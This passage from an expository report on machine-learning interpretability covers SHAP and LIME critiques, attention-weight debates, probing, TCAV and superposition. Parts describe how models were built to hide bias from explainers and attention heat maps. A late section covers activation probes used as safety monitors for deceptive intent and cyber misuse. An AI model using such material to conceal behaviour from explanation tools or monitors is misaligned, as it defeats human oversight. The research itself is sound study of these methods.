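| Conditional | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

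Kumar and colleagues called the choice between the interventional and conditional methods a catch-22. The interventional method requires the model to score applicants with a job and no home, who do not appear in the data. The model has learned little about such cases, yet its output for them affects the explanation. The conditional method avoids impossible applicants, but it can credit a feature that the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one that it does. Some researchers want this, since it can reveal that a model uses a stand-in for race, while others regard it as a paradox.

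They also showed that duplicating a column can change a conditional explanation. Suppose the conditional method had produced the original values of 0, 10, 20 and 50, and someone adds an exact copy of home ownership as a third feature. The job's share rises from 20 to 23.3, while the home and its copy get 13.3 each. The job now comes first, although no applicant's score has changed.

Missing values matter even more when a company wants to hide a model's bias. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built biased models whose bias did not appear in either method's explanations. A SHAP report that shows no bias is therefore weak evidence that a lender's model is fair, though the result is not evidence that ordinary models mislead in this way.

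### A contribution is not an effect

If the loan applicant lost their job, their score would fall by 30 points, from 50 to 20. The job's Shapley value is 20, the average of those 30 points and the 10 points that a job would add for someone without a home.

Kumar and colleagues gave an example in which even the direction is misleading. A model has one input x, which averages 0 with a variance of 1 across the population, and its output is

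f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Someone who reads this as "x helped me" might try to increase x further, but the output is highest at x = 1, so any change to x lowers it.

Kumar and colleagues also questioned whether the uniqueness proof should count for much. The classical proof requires that a feature's contribution to the sum of two games equal the sum of its contributions to each game. Game theorists themselves had called this requirement "mathematically convenient". It suits models that add up separate effects better than it suits others. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one is much larger than the rest.

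Such problems can arise even without approximation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrated that exact Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to relevant ones. A feature counts as relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that, for any number of yes/no inputs, there are functions for which Shapley values give an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one. Both papers prove that bad cases exist, but the second left open how common they are.

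### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against it.

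Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On a dataset that described criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on photographs divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

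LIME and SHAP can disagree without either having failed. In the loan example, LIME with narrow weights gives 30 and 40, the drops in score from losing the job or the home, while SHAP gives 20 and 30. Each pair is correct by its own definition. But few users choose a method for its definition. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another 25 people, the participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option. Their most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%) and that one explanation matched intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, which defeats the purpose of using an explanation to find something unexpected.

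Only 14 participants reported encountering the problem in their own work. The paper's most striking figure, that 86% resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or not at all, is based on those 14. Two of them suggested measuring fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

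### Why some questions have no answer in the numbers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of the problem with f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means the same as before, except that the baseline output can now be an average over some data. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

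Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their score. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Income can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline data lie outside the small range in question.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it.

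Neural networks of reasonable size normally satisfy the second assumption.

The proof is easiest to follow with income as the only feature. Completeness then requires income's contribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose two models both give the applicant a score of 50, but near the applicant's income, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other. Changing the functions far from that income can give both models any average, for example 20. Income's contribution is then 50 − 20 = 30 in both models, so nobody can tell from it whether a small increase in income would raise or lower the score. For several features, linearity reduces the problem to this case.

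Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model whose score falls, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising one whose score rises. For every rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin does equally well.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more informative for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

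Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. They calculated that, for ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which the output depends on those pixels, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the model's output can change as the input changes. This method requires a precise question and many more runs than a typical explanation does.

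The result does not contradict SHAP's own definition, so a contribution of 30 still correctly describes how the applicant's score differs from the average. The theorem also does not strictly apply to models built from decision trees, on which people often use SHAP, because their outputs change in steps. A similar construction would probably work for them.

A newer paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every feature above or below every other. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking then changes from run to run, a stable one is wrong about one of the models, and one that ties the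 two features is incomplete. The core argument takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

### Replacing the black box

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that criminal justice, medicine and other fields where mistakes can ruin lives should stop using opaque models rather than rely on unreliable explanations of them. Rudin wrote that these explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

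An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different variables. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Because their formula depended on race, they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objected that COMPAS might depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

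Rudin also called it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to understand the results helped the team find errors in the data. For predicting rearrest, a list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest for

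- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three.

COMPAS uses over 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error.

Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

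Philosophers have disputed the claim that an imperfect explanation is useless. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, pointed out that the natural sciences deliberately use models that are simplified and strictly speaking false. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can still make doctors who work with AI more accurate. These replies answer the general objection that explanations must be wrong. They don't defend an explanation that attributes a decision to race when the model never used it, because a defendant would want to know whether race was used.

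Others doubt that a model can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. Predictors built from the explanations alone lost little of the black box's accuracy. The paper acknowledges that such a predictor could score well for the wrong reasons, and that the test doesn't measure whether a person would understand the explanation.

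Models labelled "interpretable" can also be harder to understand than the label suggests. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, noted that many supposedly interpretable networks have one readable component and are otherwise opaque. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites a study of two public policy areas in which interpretable models were not always easier to explain than black boxes. It adds that explanation after the fact is the only option for existing systems that nobody can replace.

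Rudin's case is strongest for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, where trying an interpretable model takes little effort. It is much weaker for language models, which have no interpretable alternative of similar ability. The proposal to report the accuracy of interpretable models withstands all of these objections, because it would show how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by using an interpretable model in each case.

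### Use in industry, medicine and law

The high use of feature attribution that Moshkovitz and colleagues found in their survey includes the use of saliency maps as well as LIME and SHAP. Madsen and colleagues, relying on studies from 2019 and 2022, report that banks and insurers use post-hoc explanations for loan and risk assessments. Such firms often lack staff who can build a competitive interpretable model, so they use a ready-made black box and think about explanations later.

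LIME and SHAP are convenient because they work with almost any model, while Rudin complained that standard toolkits offered little for building interpretable models. Habit also favours them. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, 23% of the reasons for preferring an explanation were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables. But the software doesn't protect users from misreading its output. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports discovering during development that the obvious way to read LIME's results reversed every coefficient, and adding an automatic test to catch the mistake.

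Legal demands for explanations may make such tools more appealing, but it is less clear that an explanation from SHAP would satisfy those demands. Rudin observed that European data protection law did not make clear whether an explanation must be accurate or faithful to the model. Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, called post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" and of little value to lawmakers who want transparency, but they also warned that interpretable models can perform worse in medicine and other fields.

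Researchers have been slow to apply strict standards to their own methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation, and one paper in three offered only anecdotal evidence that its method worked. Much of the later criticism also comes from a small group of researchers. Himabindu Lakkaraju co-wrote the Slack, Krishna and Madsen papers, and Been Kim, who worked on three of the saliency tests, co-wrote the impossibility theorems. The validity of the proofs doesn't depend on who wrote them, but the evidence about what practitioners do comes from a few small studies.

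LIME and SHAP have survived as ways to form hypotheses about a model, such as that the newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting", but they have held up less well as ways to test them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. But a value near zero can also result from effects that cancel out when averaged over different combinations of rules. Researchers can test whether dropping a rule matters by recalculating the benefit without it.

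## Do attention weights and probes show what a model uses?

Researchers who can look inside a network have options beyond methods such as LIME and SHAP. In the 2010s, many who worked on language models relied on attention weights, which the network computes anyway, or on probes, small classifiers that they trained on its activations. Both make it easy to mistake information that is available inside a network for information that determines its output.

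### Why attention weights looked like an explanation

Suppose a network has to decide whether the review "A dull film" is positive or negative. It first turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. An attention layer then gives each state hᵢ a weight αᵢ and adds up the weighted states:

c = Σ αᵢhᵢ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If they are 0.1 for "A", 0.8 for "dull" and 0.1 for "film", it seems natural to conclude that the network classified the review as negative because of "dull". This explanation seemed to require no extra work, because the network already computes the weights for every input and anyone can draw them as a heat map over the text.

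But a word's hidden state can also contain information about other words. Many networks of the time read the whole text in both directions before the attention layer, so the state for "film" could also encode that the film is dull. Suppose each state is a single number, 0 for "A" and −4 for both "dull" and "film". The weighted sum is then −3.6. Swapping the weights of "dull" and "film" changes neither the sum nor the prediction, but the heat map now highlights "film".

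### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that this happens in trained networks. They argued that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On movie reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1 for both. When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients on movie reviews rose to about 0.65. Much of the mismatch therefore probably arose because the original network's hidden states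 mixed information from different words.

Jain and Wallace then changed only the weights, keeping everything else fixed. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but another set that highlighted "was" gave practically the same output. They found such alternatives for many texts in all their datasets. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the output.

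In an independent study, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied an easier test to attention. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter, and ignored how those states relate to words. Removing the state with the highest weight usually left the decision unchanged. They also removed states one after another until the decision changed. In 10 of 16 models that mixed information between words, removing states in an order based on gradients took fewer removals than going by attention weights for more than half of the texts. The attention order often did better than a random one, so Serrano and Smith called attention a noisy predictor of importance.

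### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's weak correlations convincing but objected to their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them, and so had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

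Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. When they fixed all the weights to be equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They set aside the two news datasets, since weights that a network does not need are poor evidence for either side. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights varied between them. The weights varied a lot for records of patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less remarkable.

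Next, they trained a network to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On movie reviews, a copy scored 0.905, compared with the original's 0.902, although its weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. On the diabetes records, a similar difference lowered the score to 0.690. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different weights can support equally good predictions, but their method exaggerated how easily this happens.

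Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple model that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights from another source. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from reviews | Full movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
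| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copy with different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself, so normal training tends to put weight on words that are informative on their own. On both kinds of review, the copy's weights were worse than equal weights. Both papers can be right. In the "dull film" example, a network can put most of its weight on "film" if its state at that word carries information from "dull", but a model given only the word "film" learns nothing from it.

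### What both sides accepted

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the alternative weights were a reason for caution when looking for "one true, faithful interpretation", but that attention could still provide plausible explanations. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not the ground truth and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

A year later all four published *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* together (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020). They called it misleading to present attention weights as a heat map over the original words. In their alternative, one model scores the words, by attention or any other method, and the highest-scoring words become a snippet. A separate classifier then learns to make predictions from the snippets alone. A user can be certain that the classifier relied only on the snippet, but can't be sure why the first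 model picked those words or how the classifier used them.

Whether attention explains anything also depends on the task. AIhub's summary of the reply, in *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), cautioned against a "one-size-fits-all stance". *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the debate and reported that changing the weights does much more damage when a network translates or compares two sentences than when it classifies a single text. It also described an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to rely on gendered words while giving those words little attention. The attention heat maps misled people into believing that the networks were unbiased.

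*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) solves part of the original problem mathematically by removing the component of the weights that cannot affect the weighted sum. In the example, the weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and the swapped weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 both become 0.1, 0.45, 0.45. The result is unique, but "film" still gets as much weight as "dull" because the weights still apply to hidden states.

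### What a probe can and cannot tell

To find out whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, a researcher can run it on sentences whose words have labels, record the activations h for each word, and train a probe to predict the labels from them. The model itself does not change. A linear probe computes one score for each label and picks the highest:

scores = Ah + b

The probe learns A and b, and its accuracy on new sentences measures how well it can predict the labels from the activations. Researchers found that probes could predict parts of speech, sentence structure and much else, and many took this as evidence of what the models had learned about language.

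The pixel network from the beginning of the report shows why a probe's high accuracy doesn't mean that the model uses the information the probe detects. One of the network's hidden neurons is active when the left half of the row outweighs the right, and the other when the right outweighs the left. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first always identifies the heavier half. But the network's output is 1 minus the sum of the two activations, so it doesn't depend on which half is heavier, and it is 0 for both 1000 and 0001.

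A probe can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorises that "walk" is a verb. The probe then only needs to recognise the word, so its success isn't evidence that the model has identified the word's role in the sentence.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. "Walk" might always count as a preposition, for example. No language model could have learned these labels, so they reasoned that a probe could predict them only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as

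selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using 45 parts of speech. An MLP probe is a small neural network with its own hidden layer.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

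The large MLP predicted random labels almost as accurately as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the grammatical labels is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe was nearly as accurate on the grammatical labels and much more selective, but it still learned 71.2% of the random labels. Dropout, the most popular way to keep probes simple, did not reliably improve selectivity.

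Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to matter. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored well mainly because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the reasoning behind the test. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, that would make it the least selective method the researchers tried, but their other tests suggested the opposite. They doubted that success on random labels comes only from the probe, because a model's activations identify the words, and a method that makes good use of the model will pick up on that information too.

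Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for judging probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to current language models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run (activation patching) will work. Success depends on where in the chain of reasoning the state comes from, so the control shuffles labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. But passing this test shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

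### Removing the information

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can take it away. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction w, the removal is

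h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

In the pixel network, the direction that shows which half is heavier is (1, −1). For the row 1000, removing this direction changes the hidden activations from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output is still 0, which confirms that the network did not use this information.

Removing directions from a large model can damage it regardless of what the directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words from its last layer. Before any removal, that accuracy was about 94%.

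| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words, property removed (%) | Words, random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

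The probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. Information about broad parts of speech did matter, mostly for grammatical words. When the words were hidden from BERT, removing this information cut its accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT then replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

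The result for grammatical relations is less convincing. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. With the words hidden, both kinds of removal gave the same accuracy, 4.67%.

The result for phrase boundaries holds only for the last layer with the words visible. When the words were hidden, as they are during most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, and removing it from the middle layers had the largest effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer rely on them by the last layer.

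Elazar and colleagues also warned that their method removes only information that a linear probe can read, and can also remove correlated information. They found that later layers sometimes recovered the removed information. A large drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that a model uses something closely related to the property, but the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

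### Testing for concepts in images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used linear classifiers to ask whether a concept such as "striped" affects an image classifier's output. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), has four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations in one layer. The direction v that separates them is the concept activation vector.
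3. For each picture of a zebra, calculate whether moving its activations slightly along v would raise the score for "zebra".
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

The calculation in the third step multiplies v by the gradient of the class score h:

S = ∇h · v

An ordinary probe has no such step. In the pixel network, the gradient of the output is (−1, −1) whenever both activations can vary freely. Its dot product with (1, −1) is 0, which correctly shows that the output is not sensitive to which half is heavier.

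Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and kept only concepts with consistent scores. In two widely used classifiers, stripes mattered for recognising zebras and red for recognising fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender.

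They also trained networks on captioned pictures, some with wrong captions, then tested them without the captions to see which networks had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested TCAV on artificial images in which they controlled how concepts and classes were related. They trained a network on images in which triangles were the only red shapes, and tested it on the class "striped triangles". TCAV gave high scores to "striped", "triangle" and "red". Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on colour. "Red" scored high because its direction included part of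 the direction for "triangle".

The choice of layer could reverse a result. In the same artificial world, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next, although the linear classifiers were more than 93% accurate in both. Layers disagreed completely on only 5.5% of the scores for the artificial images and 2.1% for ordinary photographs. Nicolson and colleagues recommended testing several layers and checking which concepts have similar directions.

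*ICON decomposition* (2026) lists the same weaknesses and adds that small changes to the example pictures can shift scores substantially. TCAV goes further than a probe because it measures whether the output is sensitive to a direction, but nobody can be sure that the direction represents only the concept in its label.

### Probes as cheap detectors

Despite these criticisms, linear probes became popular again in 2025 and 2026, and researchers began to use them as alternatives to sparse autoencoders. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, describes how probes went from a diagnostic technique to a safety monitor. It cites 2025 studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and signs of deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read the text.

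A probe adds only a small calculation at each step because the model has already computed the activations, whereas a second language model that checks the output has to process all of the text again. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses probes to score every token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes, so that the system can intervene partway through a harmful answer. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that runs probes on live traffic and can stop a request before the next token.

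These probes support a weaker claim than researchers made for probes in the 2010s. A probe for parts of speech was meant to show how a model handles language, so it mattered whether the model used the information and whether the probe had learned the task itself. A misuse detector only has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so it can rely on information that has no effect on the model's output and can learn part of the task itself. The cyber misuse detector uses a small recurrent network instead of the usual linear probe because it is more accurate. Hewitt and Liang would have wanted to know how much such a probe could memorise, but for a detector the extra capacity is useful if it also works on new cases.

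A detector can still fail because of what it has learned. Security professionals and criminals discuss the same vulnerabilities, and permitted requests often differ only slightly from forbidden ones. A probe that had only learned to recognise talk of hacking could do well in a test against ordinary conversations and then block security professionals. Its developers can discover this by testing it on legitimate security work, without knowing how the model uses the information the probe detects.

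## Why were single neurons taken up, given up and taken up again?

A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for, because someone has to supply the labels. Researchers who study single neurons instead pick a neuron, find which inputs activate it, and try to say what those inputs have in common. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a researcher could describe the neurons one by one and then read from the weights how the network combines them. Vision researchers took up this idea in the 2010s, and much of the field had dropped it by 2023. In autumn 2026, several groups argued that dropping it had been a mistake.

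### Finding out what activates a neuron

The easiest method is to run a network on many images and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. Feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues turned into a practical tool in 2017, makes a new image instead. It starts from random noise x, computes the gradient of the neuron's activation a, and repeatedly changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation:

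x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η is the size of each step. The result may show curves, fur or dog snouts.

The first hidden neuron of the pixel network has the weights 1, 2, −2 and −1, so feature visualisation would produce the row 1100, which gives an activation of 3. This correctly suggests that the neuron responds when the left half outweighs the right. But the picture shows only the input with the highest activation. The neuron also has an activation of 1 for the rows 0101 and 1110, which would be hard to guess from 1100 alone.

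David Bau and colleagues, also in 2017, replaced the researcher's eye with a measurement that they called network dissection. They used photographs in which people had labelled regions with concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". For each neuron they marked the region M where it was most active and compared that with the region L that carried a label:

overlap = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

If the neuron marks 100 pixels, the lamp covers 80 and the two regions share 60, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. A neuron counts as a lamp detector if its overlap with lamps across the whole collection is above a threshold and higher than its overlap with any other concept. Bau and colleagues also mixed the neurons of a layer by a random rotation, which keeps all the information but spreads it over new directions. Far fewer of the new directions matched a concept, so neurons seemed more interpretable than random directions.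 But according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the field's terminology, Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that single neurons looked no more interpretable than random combinations of them.

The most ambitious work of this period was on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues tried to explain how the classifier's neurons work together. A neuron that responded to cars, for example, received positive weights from neurons that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels. Olah and his colleagues called such a group of connected neurons a circuit.

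### Neurons with several jobs

*Zoom In* also made the problem of polysemantic neurons well known. These neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers kept finding more of them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on clusters such as "poetry" and "dice". In 2020, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

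Researchers came to doubt even the neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, the language model used in the amnesic probing experiments, by looking at the sentences that activated its neurons most. A neuron's top sentences suggested a clear theme, but the theme changed when the sentences came from a different collection. The top sentences are a tiny sample of what a neuron responds to, and they can share a theme because the collection is narrow.

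Feature visualisation doesn't depend on a collection, but Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone can alter a network so that a neuron's feature visualisation shows an unrelated picture while the neuron responds to photographs as before. This is possible because the synthetic images look nothing like photographs, and a network may process the two differently. Like the attacks on LIME and SHAP, the demonstration required deliberate tampering, so it doesn't show that ordinary visualisations are usually wrong.

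In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model do the describing. They applied the following steps to every neuron in GPT-2, an older model:

1. GPT-4 read passages together with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the activations.
3. The researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

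Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) had a description that captured more than half of the variation. Cammarata, who started the project, now gives that percentage for its most generous measure. He also recalls an equally discouraging result from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model out of 14 on a rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

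Neither result proves that the neurons had no describable function. A score can be low because GPT-4 wrote a poor description, or because it predicted the neuron's activations poorly from a good one. But in 2023 most researchers explained the low scores differently.

### Three features in two dimensions

The explanation was superposition: a network short of neurons could store extra features by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in toy networks in 2022. Suppose a network has to store three features, "car", "cat" and "dog", but has only two numbers to store them in. It can give each feature a direction in the plane at 120 degrees to the other two:

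w₁ = (1, 0)  w₂ = (−½, √3/2)  w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores three features with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃ by adding up their directions, h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applies ReLU, which turns negative results into 0. The dot product of two different directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so each reading before ReLU is the feature's own strength minus half the sum of the other two strengths.

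| Car, cat, dog | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and every reading is correct. If two are active at full strength, each reads as half its true value. A weak feature that is active alongside a strong one reads as zero.

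Superposition works better when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that used each of its two numbers for one feature and ignored the third would be wrong in 1% of inputs. But if each feature is active half of the time, two or more are active in half of all inputs, and superposition causes frequent errors. Superposition is more useful in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

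If the two stored numbers are the activations of two neurons, the first neuron has a value of 1 for cars and −0.5 for both cats and dogs, and the second has 0 for cars, 0.87 for cats and −0.87 for dogs, so neither neuron represents a single feature. The network could also rotate all three directions together without changing any reading, so which features share a neuron is largely a matter of chance. This most discouraged anyone who wanted to describe neurons one at a time. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to recover the underlying features.

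Polysemantic neurons are an observation, however, and superposition is only one possible cause of them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* complained that researchers often confused the two, and gave the example of a network that has to multiply two numbers. It can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

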